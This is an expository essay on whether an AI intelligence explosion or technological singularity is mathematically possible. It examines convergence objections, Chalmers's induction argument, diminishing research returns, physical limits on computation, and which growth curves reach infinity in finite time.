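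Growth that looks open-ended may have a ceiling that nobody has found. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that an AI's intelligence could level off at many different kinds of ceiling, some of them very far away. If a galaxy-sized superintelligence would be smarter than a star-sized one, reaching the higher level would take a long time. There might also be a maximum rate of improvement, which would delay reaching a threshold but not prevent it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, accepts that intelligence has physical and theoretical limits but suggests that they may be too distant to affect what people observe. In that case, the objection would be right about the ceiling but would not show whether progress could pass thresholds far below it.

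### Which technologies approach a limit?

Premise 1 is plausible for some technologies. Baird (2013), in *When will the technological singularity occur?*, gives the example of power generators, which can never become so efficient that they create energy out of nothing. Engines that turn heat into work have a stricter limit, which the French engineer Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824. The greatest possible efficiency is

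1 − T_cold / T_hot

where T_hot is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and T_cold is the temperature at which it gives off waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that works between 1,500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 80 percent of the heat into work. If it now manages 60 percent, successive halvings of the gap would take it to 70, 75 and 77.5 percent. An ordinary engine can't reach 80 percent while doing useful work, because it would have to run infinitely slowly. So there is a gap, it has a known size, and no improvement in the design will close it completely.

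Engineers can raise even this limit, and only 100 percent is permanently out of reach. With materials that withstand 2,000 kelvin, the maximum rises to 85 percent, and an engine that started at 60 percent would pass the old maximum after halving its distance to the new one three times.

Reliability is a less clear case. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, described improving it as a "march of nines" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine. Each further nine, to 99 percent and then to 99.9 percent, takes as much work as the first. Karpathy had an apparently perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. His team at Tesla later got through two or three nines in about five years, and he said there were still more to go.

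This fits the objection well. Each nine closes 90 percent of the remaining gap to perfect reliability, as premise 1 requires, and takes the same amount of work, so it also takes the same amount of time if the team's pace doesn't change. The car would therefore never be perfectly reliable. But it doesn't have to be perfect to replace a human driver. Patel put the human average at one mistake every 400,000 miles, so a car that makes one every 40 miles would need four more nines to match it. At two or three nines every five years, that would take roughly seven to ten years.

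Whether progress seems to approach a limit also depends on the measure. As the car improves, the share of miles it drives without a mistake rises from 97.5 percent to 99.99975 percent, which looks like a tiny gain just below a ceiling. Over the same period, the average distance between mistakes grows 10,000-fold. That distance has no evident upper bound, although events such as rockfalls might impose one, and each tenfold increase takes the same amount of work. Anyone who says that a technology is closing a fraction of a gap must say what they are measuring and why the singularity should depend on that measure rather than the other.

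Progress on one measure can even leave another unchanged. *Zeno's Paradoxes*, a set of LSE lecture notes, gives an example from geometry. In a triangle whose sides are all 1 unit long, the two upper sides form a path 2 units long from one end of the base to the other. Folding the peak down to the base creates two peaks, each half as high, but the path is still 2 units long. After ten folds, the peaks are less than a thousandth of their original height and the path looks like the straight base, but it is still twice as long. Similarly, machines could make progress towards indistinguishability without making any towards functional integration.

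A flat record is not enough to show that a law of nature limits a technology, as one limits the heat engine. Baird notes that by 2013 the aeroplane speed record had stood for 37 years, but no law of physics forbids a faster aeroplane. He distinguishes limits set by the laws of nature from limits set by resources. A bridge from New York to Paris is physically possible, but it costs more than any country can afford. Resource limits can move when a country becomes richer or a material becomes cheaper.

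Shrinking gains are not enough to show that progress has a limit either. Gains of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 might be the start of a series whose total never exceeds 2, while gains of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 might be the start of the harmonic series, whose total grows without limit. With imprecise measurements, the two would be hard to tell apart after three steps.

Better evidence would be an independent reason to believe in a ceiling, like Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, together with a record of the gap shrinking by a similar fraction at each step. To support the objection, the ceiling would also have to be at or below the level of technology that counts as the singularity. Baird concludes that the singularity will never occur, but he defines it as technological advance becoming essentially infinite. Physical limits are a good reason to reject a singularity of that kind, but they do not rule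 out a machine that is better than people at designing machines, unless one of those limits lies below that level.

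## Gains that shrink with each generation

Unlike a heat engine, each machine in Good's intelligence explosion designs its successor, so each generation's gain depends on how good the machines are at design. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated a version of the convergence objection that fits this case, which holds that each generation of AI may bring a smaller improvement than the last, so that even an endless series of improvements adds up to very little.

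### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers writes "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than any human and "AI++" for superintelligence. He argues from one to the other by mathematical induction, a form of proof that establishes something for the first item in a series and then shows that it carries over from each item to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, and let δ (the Greek letter delta) be the amount by which AI₁ is the more intelligent of the two. A later system counts as AIₙ₊₁ only if AIₙ created it and it is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. The argument has three premises:

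1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above zero, if there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The first premise is true by definition. The third could fail if intelligence is measured on an odd scale, so Chalmers suggests making δ a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If every system is at least 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as humans.

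The second premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people, at level 1, can design systems up to level 1.1. A system at that level is 10 percent more intelligent than people, so it can design a system 10 percent better than the best people can design, at level 1.21. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

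The argument also does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works for a narrower ability, such as programming, if better programmers can write AI systems that program even better than they do. Programming ability would then explode, along with any other ability that rises with it. Chalmers leaves open which abilities those are.

In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers reports a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, we train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at every teaching task, including teaching teachers. She could then train an even better teacher, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis may well fail here, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce teachers who are 10 percent better, and human brains have a limited capacity to learn. The parody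 has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make an explosion likely. Support for the proportionality thesis has to come from facts about designing AI.

### When shrinking gains have a ceiling

Chalmers himself raises the doubt that, beyond a certain point, a 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The product of these gains, 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, approaches about 1.21, so even an endless series would raise intelligence only about 21 percent above its starting level. If the first gain is 100 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the limit is about 4.8 times the starting level. The first gain would have to be more than 450 percent for the limit to be 100 times the starting level.

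Walsh's ceiling of twice the starting value comes from halving the amount added each time, rather than the percentage gain. The ceiling is double only if the first addition is half the starting value. A larger first addition would give a higher ceiling.

Gains can also shrink at every generation without any ceiling. Suppose the gain is 10 percent divided by the number of the generation: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on. The first two gains are the same as in Chalmers's example, but the long run is different:

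| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 1,000 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5%, … | 4.76 | 4.77 | 4.77 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 2.10 | None |
| 10% every time | 2.59 | About 10^41 | None |

The level has a ceiling exactly when the gains have a finite sum. Multiplying 1.1 by 1.05 gives 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 plus a small extra term, so the final level is at least 1 plus the sum of the gains. It is at most e raised to that sum, because 1 + x is never more than e^x. Gains that start at 10 percent and halve each generation add up to 20 percent, so their ceiling is between 1.20 and 1.22. The gains in the third row are a tenth of the harmonic series, which has no finite sum, so the level eventually passes any bound.

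Roman Yampolskiy uses the same series against Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* to show that diminishing returns need not imply a limit. But this kind of growth can be very slow. The system in the third row takes about 620 generations to double, 6 billion to reach ten times its starting level and 6 × 10^19 to reach 100 times. At one generation per second, the last would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Yampolskiy's other suggestion, that the system's discoveries may have more effect on its intelligence as it improves, is more useful to defenders of an intelligence explosion. In that case, the gains need not shrink at all.

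### McDermott's objection

Chalmers quotes McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, as calling the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition under which each system in the series exceeds its creator by at least a fixed positive amount, δ, so the increases cannot shrink to zero.

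This answers the formal point but leaves the second premise open to the same objection. With the same gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, and δ at 10 percent, the first system is 10 percent more intelligent than its human creators and qualifies as AI₁. The system it builds is only 5 percent better, so by definition it is not an AI₂. If AI₁ can do no better than that, the second premise is false at the first step. McDermott's series is therefore not a counterexample to the argument's logic, but the argument would still fail if real AI systems behaved that way. Chalmers accepted that the premise is open to question. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in the symposium on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

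McDermott also objected that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs an extendible method only for the short step from human-level AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods.

How badly must proportionality fail for McDermott to be right? In a simple model, a system at level x can design a successor at level 1.1 × x^p, where people are at level 1. If p is 1, the proportionality thesis holds exactly. If p is 1/2, design ability grows only as the square root of intelligence, and the gains are 10, 4.9, 2.4 percent and so on, almost the series that worried Chalmers. For any p below 1, there is a ceiling at 1.1^(1/(1 − p)):

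| p | Ceiling (human level = 1) | Generations to pass 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | Never |
| 0.98 | 117 | 168 |
| 0.99 | 13,781 | 66 |
| 1 | None | 49 |

Any permanent shortfall from proportionality, however small, creates a ceiling. With p at 0.99, the ceiling is high enough that AI still passes Chalmers's threshold, only 17 generations later than it would with no shortfall. With p at 0.9, AI never reaches three times the human level. The model assumes that p is the same at every level of intelligence, but nobody has shown this, and nobody knows the value of p.

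### Is design ability proportional to intelligence?

Chalmers discusses three "structural obstacles" to an intelligence explosion. Human intelligence may be close to the maximum. More intelligent systems may be possible but beyond our power to build, which he calls a failure of takeoff. Or we may be able to build them and then run into diminishing returns. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the three, but he thinks a lack of motivation to build better systems is more likely to prevent an explosion than any structural obstacle.

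His answer on diminishing returns is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. He suggests that Alan Turing was not enormously more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. If so, a 10 percent increase in intelligence might lead to a next-generation gain of well over 10 percent.

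Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns will hold up over a long series of improvements. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms seem right, and the example shows at most that returns to design talent can be high at one moment.

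Walsh had already distinguished between being good at a task and being good at improving one's ability to do it. Walsh observed in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but that people still had to improve the deep learning algorithms. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general. Walsh's observation about deep learning is now out of date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and run experiments to improve AI systems. Walsh's distinction still matters, because those cases do not show that research ability rises in proportion to other abilities.

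Even if returns don't diminish, the process might get stuck. A system that improves only by small steps could reach a design that no small change makes better, even if better designs exist. Chalmers answers that designers can also recognize a promising design that is quite different from the current one and build it directly. He adds that a design with many features can be changed in many ways, so there are likely to be more ways to improve it.

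He also argues from the size of the space of possible designs. He would find it extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he describes the hundred billion or so human minds so far as the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds. This makes it plausible that better minds than ours are possible, but it does not show how much better they could be. For example, there are infinitely many possible programs for playing tic-tac-toe, but none can beat a player who makes no mistakes.

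### Where a ceiling might come from

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses games to show how intelligence might have an upper bound. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a player with a perfect strategy, which is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end takes far more computing power than anyone has. Chess programs can therefore keep approaching perfection without reaching it.

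The real world is much richer than chess, but Hutter thinks intelligence may have a maximum there too. He uses a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well an agent achieves its goals on average across a very wide range of environments, with more weight on simple ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could come ever closer to the top score without reaching it, as the convergence objection supposes.

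How much this matters depends on where people are on the scale. A score of 0.001 would leave room for a thousandfold improvement, but if people score 0.9, even a perfect agent would be only 11 percent better. Hutter doubts that people are close to the top but says he cannot rule it out. He also warns that the numerical gap can mislead, because in a contest between nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who wins everything, as a fraction of a second can in a race.

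Physics sets extremely high ceilings on computation. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is a constant of nature, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. For a kilogram of matter, counting all of its mass as energy, the maximum is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Kurzweil uses a lower figure of 10^42 calculations per second for a "cold" one-kilogram computer, and about 10^90 for the whole universe. He estimates that the one-kilogram computer would be 10^16 times as powerful as all human brains together, so computing power equal to that of all those brains would have to double 53 times to reach even this lower ceiling.

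Present technology has much lower limits. Thorstad notes that the best circuits have transistors about ten times as wide as an atom, so three more halvings would make them about as wide as a single atom. Denser chips also need more energy and are harder to cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These limits could slow progress long before the limits on computation itself mattered, unless engineers found another way to build computers.

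Bottlenecks can limit how much an algorithm speeds up. If one-tenth of a program's running time cannot be shortened, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. Making the rest 10 times as fast makes the whole program 5.3 times as fast, and making it 1,000 times as fast raises that only to 9.9. Thorstad argues that self-improvement has many such components, including mining materials and building factories, and that a single one that is hard to speed up could delay the whole process.

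Data might also run short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI could improve by absorbing the contents of the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that knowledge and has not become superintelligent. His reply is a fair warning against expecting too much from reading, although no single person has read the whole library.

Some problems are so hard that extra computing power makes little difference. Checking every possible selection from a list of n items takes 2^n steps, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Walsh adds that no improvement in performance will solve undecidable problems, for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *The Singularity May Be Near* accepts this but argues that it doesn't limit an intelligence explosion, because a machine can be superintelligent without solving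 such problems and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

### Does faster hardware mean more intelligence?

A high limit on computing power implies a high limit on intelligence only if more power makes machines more intelligent. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. The usual reply is that enough speed would have much the same effect as intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's argument that a machine with general intelligence might think up to a million times faster than a human, and so do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says that even if human thinking were close to the best possible, such a being would be as far beyond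 us as we are beyond dogs.

Thorstad doubts that past gains in hardware have had this effect. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a roughly 33-million-fold increase, but it would be odd to say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

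This evidence depends heavily on the scale. Chess and Go performance is usually given as an Elo rating, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises by the same number of points each year therefore improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad is right that defenders of an explosion should say which measure of intelligence they mean, but he should do the same for his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

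### Do good ideas run out?

In *The Singularity is not coming*, AI researcher François Chollet (2012) built a small model in which discoveries run out. A field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and take the most valuable combination of remaining discoveries that this effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

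Chollet then applied the idea to an AI that does research on itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The total value of its discoveries therefore levels off, and so does its speed. Because the discoveries keep getting smaller, its rate of progress falls towards zero, "like that of a frustrated grad student". He answered the objection that breakthroughs open up new fields in the same way, arguing that the supply of possible breakthroughs is also finite.

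This model assumes its ceiling, because a finite list of discoveries has a finite total value. Chollet says that with infinitely many discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort. The figures for the first three researchers also do not fit a constant rate of decline, since the second contributes 61 percent less than the first but the third only 21 percent less than the second. Chollet concedes that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available. If that early progress were enough to produce superintelligence, the later slowdown would not prevent it.

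In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is an increase of about 7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

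Thorstad bases much of his case on these shrinking gains. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but for less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is doing the research. Even a small decline in productivity would add up to a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

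Bloom and his co-authors compare research effort with percentage growth. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* pointed out that ideas are getting harder to find on that scale, and asked why it should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip with 3,500 transistors adds 3,500 more, whereas the doubling that ended at 114 billion added 57 billion. Both count as equal progress on a percentage scale, but the later one added 16 million times as many transistors.

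The more important reply is that progress need not approach a limit even though research productivity is falling. Transistor numbers kept doubling every two years while each researcher's contribution halved every decade, because the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for it. Each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the last. Bloom and colleagues give the same explanation for exponential growth in general. The extra research on chips had to come from hiring people, but AI could do the extra research on AI itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes models in which ideas become harder to find but an AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same computers. Progress may then speed up, provided that the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty. It may also fail to speed up, since twice as many researchers working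 at the same time usually achieve less than twice as much, and ideas about AI may run out faster than ideas about chips.

Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not provided it. He does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He disagrees with Chalmers partly about speed, since he considers even exponential growth too slow in many cases to count as an explosion. He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold. But at that pace, AI would go from the human level to 100 times the human level in a little over thirteen years, well within the decades that Chalmers allows. Falling research productivity could therefore rule out an explosion that takes months while leaving enough time for superintelligence on Chalmers's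 schedule.

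## Which growth curves reach infinity in finite time

If the gains from one generation of AI to the next never shrank, intelligence would have no ceiling, but it could still be finite on every date. A singularity in the strict sense requires a quantity to pass every finite level before a fixed date. Whether that happens depends on how the quantity's speed of growth changes as it rises.

### Five patterns of growth

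A is the growing quantity, and A′ is its speed of growth. A growth equation gives A′ for each value of A, and its solution gives A at each time t. In the table, A₀ is the value of A at time 0, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and log is the natural logarithm.

| Pattern | Speed of growth | In words | Level at time t | Finite-time singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A′ = k | The speed never changes | A₀ + kt | No |
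| Exponential | A′ = kA | The speed is proportional to the level | A₀e^(kt) | No |
| Doubly exponential | A′ = kA log A | The percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially | A₀^(e^(kt)), for A₀ above 1 | No |
| Hyperbolic | A′ = kA^r, with r above 1 | The speed is proportional to a power of the level greater than one | A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(r − 1)) | Yes, at T = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r − 1)) |
| Logistic | A′ = kA(1 − A/K) | Growth is almost exponential at first and stops at the ceiling K | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)) | No |

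In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Sandberg uses the logistic equation, in slightly different notation, for knowledge with a ceiling.

A logistic curve is hard to recognise early on because it starts out looking like an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated how the two diverge. When the logistic curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is only 15 percent higher. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. So if measurements still fit an exponential to within 15 percent, any ceiling must be more than seven times the present level, but it could also be a million times higher. Modis also argues for an upper bound on the ceiling, because he thinks that growth short of about a tenth of its final size cannot seriously affect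 society. He generalises this from cases such as American oil production, and it does not follow from the equation.

### An exponent slightly above 1

Hyperbolic growth needs only a small departure from exponential growth. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent r as (n + 1)/n and starts the quantity at 1, with k also equal to 1. The solution is

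A = (n / (n − t))^n

which has a singularity at time n. If n is 10, the exponent is 1.1. At time 5, the level is (10/5)^10, or 1,024, while an exponential that started at the same level and speed is at about 148. At time 9, the levels are 10 billion and about 8,100. At time 10, the hyperbolic formula has no value, while the exponential is at about 22,000.

An exponent closer to 1 postpones the singularity but does not remove it. With an exponent of 1.001, the singularity comes at time 1,000. At time 5, that curve is at about 150 and the exponential is at 148, so anyone with slightly imprecise measurements would mistake the curve for the exponential.

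### Exponential curves have no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which exponential growth becomes explosive. Modis objects that an exponential has no knee. The curve is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, where each step up multiplies the level by the same factor. It seems to bend on an ordinary chart, but the bend moves right as the vertical scale is extended.

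If a quantity doubles every year and a ten-year chart is just tall enough for its final level, the curve starts at about a thousandth of the chart's height, reaches a tenth about three years before the end, and reaches half one year before the end. The curve looks the same for any ten years, because moving forward by s years multiplies every level by 2^s, and rescaling the vertical axis cancels that factor. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005), published the same year as Kurzweil's book, pointed out that the knee of the curve is therefore always near the right edge, so people will always think they have just passed it.

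Kurzweil could reply that *The Six Epochs* defines the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. There can be such a stage, but its timing depends on more than the curve. The owner of the lily pond notices the last few doublings because the pond has a fixed size. In a pond a thousand times larger, the same growth would become noticeable ten doublings later.

### Is the singularity always near?

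In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, written for his blog The Technium in 2006 and reposted twenty years later, Kevin Kelly uses the missing knee of exponential curves to argue against the singularity. If the singularity is the point at which an exponential curve seems to shoot straight up, it is at the right edge of the chart wherever the chart ends, so it is always near. Kelly illustrates this with charts by Philip Winston, in which a curve looks vertical thirty years from now. If the chart continues for another ten years, the same point looks flat and a later one looks vertical. For a quantity that doubles every year, the extra decade makes the chart 1,024 times as tall, so the old peak is at about a thousandth of the new height.

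Kelly makes the same argument about Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", but that chart does not show exponential growth. It plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against how long ago they happened, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points lie close to a straight line, so the gap after each event is roughly proportional to the time left until the chart's end date. If each gap were half the time left, infinitely many events would happen before that date, as Zeno's runner passes infinitely many points before the bus stop.

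The end date is just the date someone drew the chart, so Kelly is right to distrust it. He adds that a chart drawn in 1800 would also have shown a singularity at that moment. But if the gaps between events really had been shrinking towards zero around the year 2000, they would still have been fairly long in 1800. The line on the 1800 chart would have levelled off towards the right edge, unless whoever drew it had filled the gap with recent events that later historians would leave out.

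The argument works for exponential curves if the singularity is only the part that looks steep. It fails if the singularity is a threshold. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes 1,000 during the tenth year, and that point is about nine years away at the end of the first year and already past at the end of the eleventh. The argument also fails for hyperbolic growth. The singularity on Moravec's curve is at time 10 for observers at both time 1 and time 9. They can tell how close it is from the growth rate, which is nine times as high at time 9 as at time 1.

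After the essay reappeared, a reader objected that the singularity is a phase transition and was never about rates. A phase transition, such as water freezing, is a sudden change in how a system is organised, and it can happen while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. Kelly agreed, admitted he had conflated the two ideas, and said such a transition could come "any day now".

### What is left of Kurzweil's singularity

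Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, not a mathematical singularity, since he accepts that growth rates stay finite. Winston's charts show that how vertical a curve looks depends on the chart.

Kurzweil's singularity could still be defined as the date when technology starts to change faster than people can learn about it. According to *The Six Epochs*, if scientists became a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. (A million hours is about 114 years.) Nobody with an unaided brain could follow research at that pace, even though the pace is finite.

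Plain exponential growth fits this idea poorly. If computers double in power every year, the amount added each year grows, but each doubling still takes a year, so people have as long to adjust to it as to the last. Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate is itself growing exponentially fits better. Doubling times would then shrink from a year to a month and eventually to an hour, and would pass any limit on human learning at a definite date. The idea therefore requires doubly exponential growth, or something similar, but it doesn't require growth to reach infinity.

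### The blow-up condition

There is an exact test for whether a growth equation has a singularity. Toby Ord of Oxford University derives it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), where he calls it the blow-up condition. Write the speed of growth at level A as f(A). At that speed, a tiny rise of dA takes a time of dA / f(A), just as a short distance takes a time equal to the distance divided by the speed. Adding up the times for all the tiny rises from the starting level to infinity gives

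T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the quantity passes every finite level before time T, so T is the date of the singularity. If the integral is infinite, the quantity stays finite at all times. The speed must also be greater than zero at every level from A₀ upwards. Logistic growth does not meet this condition, because its speed falls to zero at the ceiling.

León, Peralta and Villa-Morales (2014), in *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation*, credit the test to the mathematician W. F. Osgood, who published it in 1898. It applies when a quantity's speed of growth depends only on its present level. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, extends it to quantities whose speed also depends on a gradually fading record of past levels. Some of these quantities have a singularity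 only because of that record and would stay finite without it.

The doubling times show how the test works. The table gives the time that each doubling takes when the quantity starts at 2:

| Speed of growth | First four doublings | Total time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | Infinite |
| A log A | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 | Infinite |
| A (log A)² | 0.72, 0.24, 0.12, 0.07 | 1.44 |
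| A² | 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.5 |

In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times have a finite sum, like the stages of Zeno's race. In the second row, which shows doubly exponential growth, the times also shrink towards zero, but only about as fast as the terms of the harmonic series, so their sum is infinite. This growth is *superexponential*, meaning that its percentage growth rate rises without bound, but it has no singularity.

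In 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten published *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He explained that a literal singularity requires doubling times that fall to zero, and that ordinary superexponential growth does not produce one. Felten also thought that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment, arguing that human output has grown that way over the long run.

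*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two conditions that can be checked without the integral. A singularity requires f(A)/A to grow without bound, and it is certain if f(A) grows at least as fast as A raised to some power greater than one. Both A log A and A (log A)² meet the first condition but not the second, so the integral is needed to show that only A (log A)² has a singularity.

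Because the integral runs to infinity, measurements over a limited range can't show whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, the level grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date, even though the first three months might look like the start of a hyperbola.

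A curve with a singularity also does not necessarily grow quickly beforehand. Moravec gives a doubly exponential curve, e^(e^t − 1), that starts at 1 and reaches about 10^64 at time 5. At time 9 its value has 3,519 digits, while the hyperbola with exponent 1.1 is at 10 billion. The hyperbola overtakes it less than 10^−955 time units before reaching infinity. If the unit is a year, no clock could measure so short a period, so the doubly exponential curve, which has no singularity, is the greater concern for anyone worried about the pace of change.

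### Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec

Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed in 2003 which kind of growth to expect. They started from models that Moravec had built in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) to express Vinge's idea mathematically. In the simplest model, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity in finite time.

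Moravec considered this too optimistic, since a new idea often makes an older one obsolete instead of multiplying its benefits, so he tried weaker assumptions. If computing power is merely proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers also grows in the same way as the power of each, total computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge, and growth again reaches infinity in finite time. This surprised him because he had expected such a mild assumption to produce slower growth.

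In the 2003 discussion, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify knowledge growing at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than one. He thought he could justify a rate proportional to A log A, where A is the amount of knowledge. His example was the internet, whose value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value of a network with n users is then proportional to n log n, whereas Metcalfe's law makes it proportional to n². Ord arrived at the same formula independently. In his version, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another.

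Moravec then showed that a small change in the growth rate can determine whether there is a singularity. If A grows at a rate proportional to A(1 + log A), its growth is doubly exponential, without a singularity, but squaring the factor in brackets restores the singularity. Multiplying the original rate by a logarithm of the logarithm instead gives triply exponential growth, still without a singularity, and this process can be continued indefinitely.

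Evidence about real networks could hardly show whether their growth has a singularity. Suppose the value to each user is n^0.1 instead of log n, so that the total is n^1.1 and growth reaches infinity in finite time. For any network of between four users and about 3 × 10^15, far more than the number of people alive, n^0.1 is smaller than log n, so the formula with the singularity gives the lower value at every observable size.

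Kurzweil's model also depends on an assumption about resources. In Sandberg's summary, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to knowledge multiplied by computing resources, and those resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge, so knowledge grows doubly exponentially. Sandberg asks why growing knowledge would not also increase the resources, and says that any such feedback would produce a singularity. That is slightly too strong, because growth would still be doubly exponential if resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge. A singularity would occur if they rose with any positive power of knowledge, even a very small one.

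Kurzweil had another reason for preferring the version without a singularity, which was that he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This is a good reason to doubt that any quantity of information will become infinite, but it does not rule out a hyperbola as a good description of growth before the curve reaches infinity.

### The same progress on different scales

All these tests assume that A is the right thing to measure, but their results depend on the choice of scale, as with chess. The Elo rating is logarithmic, so when it rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially.

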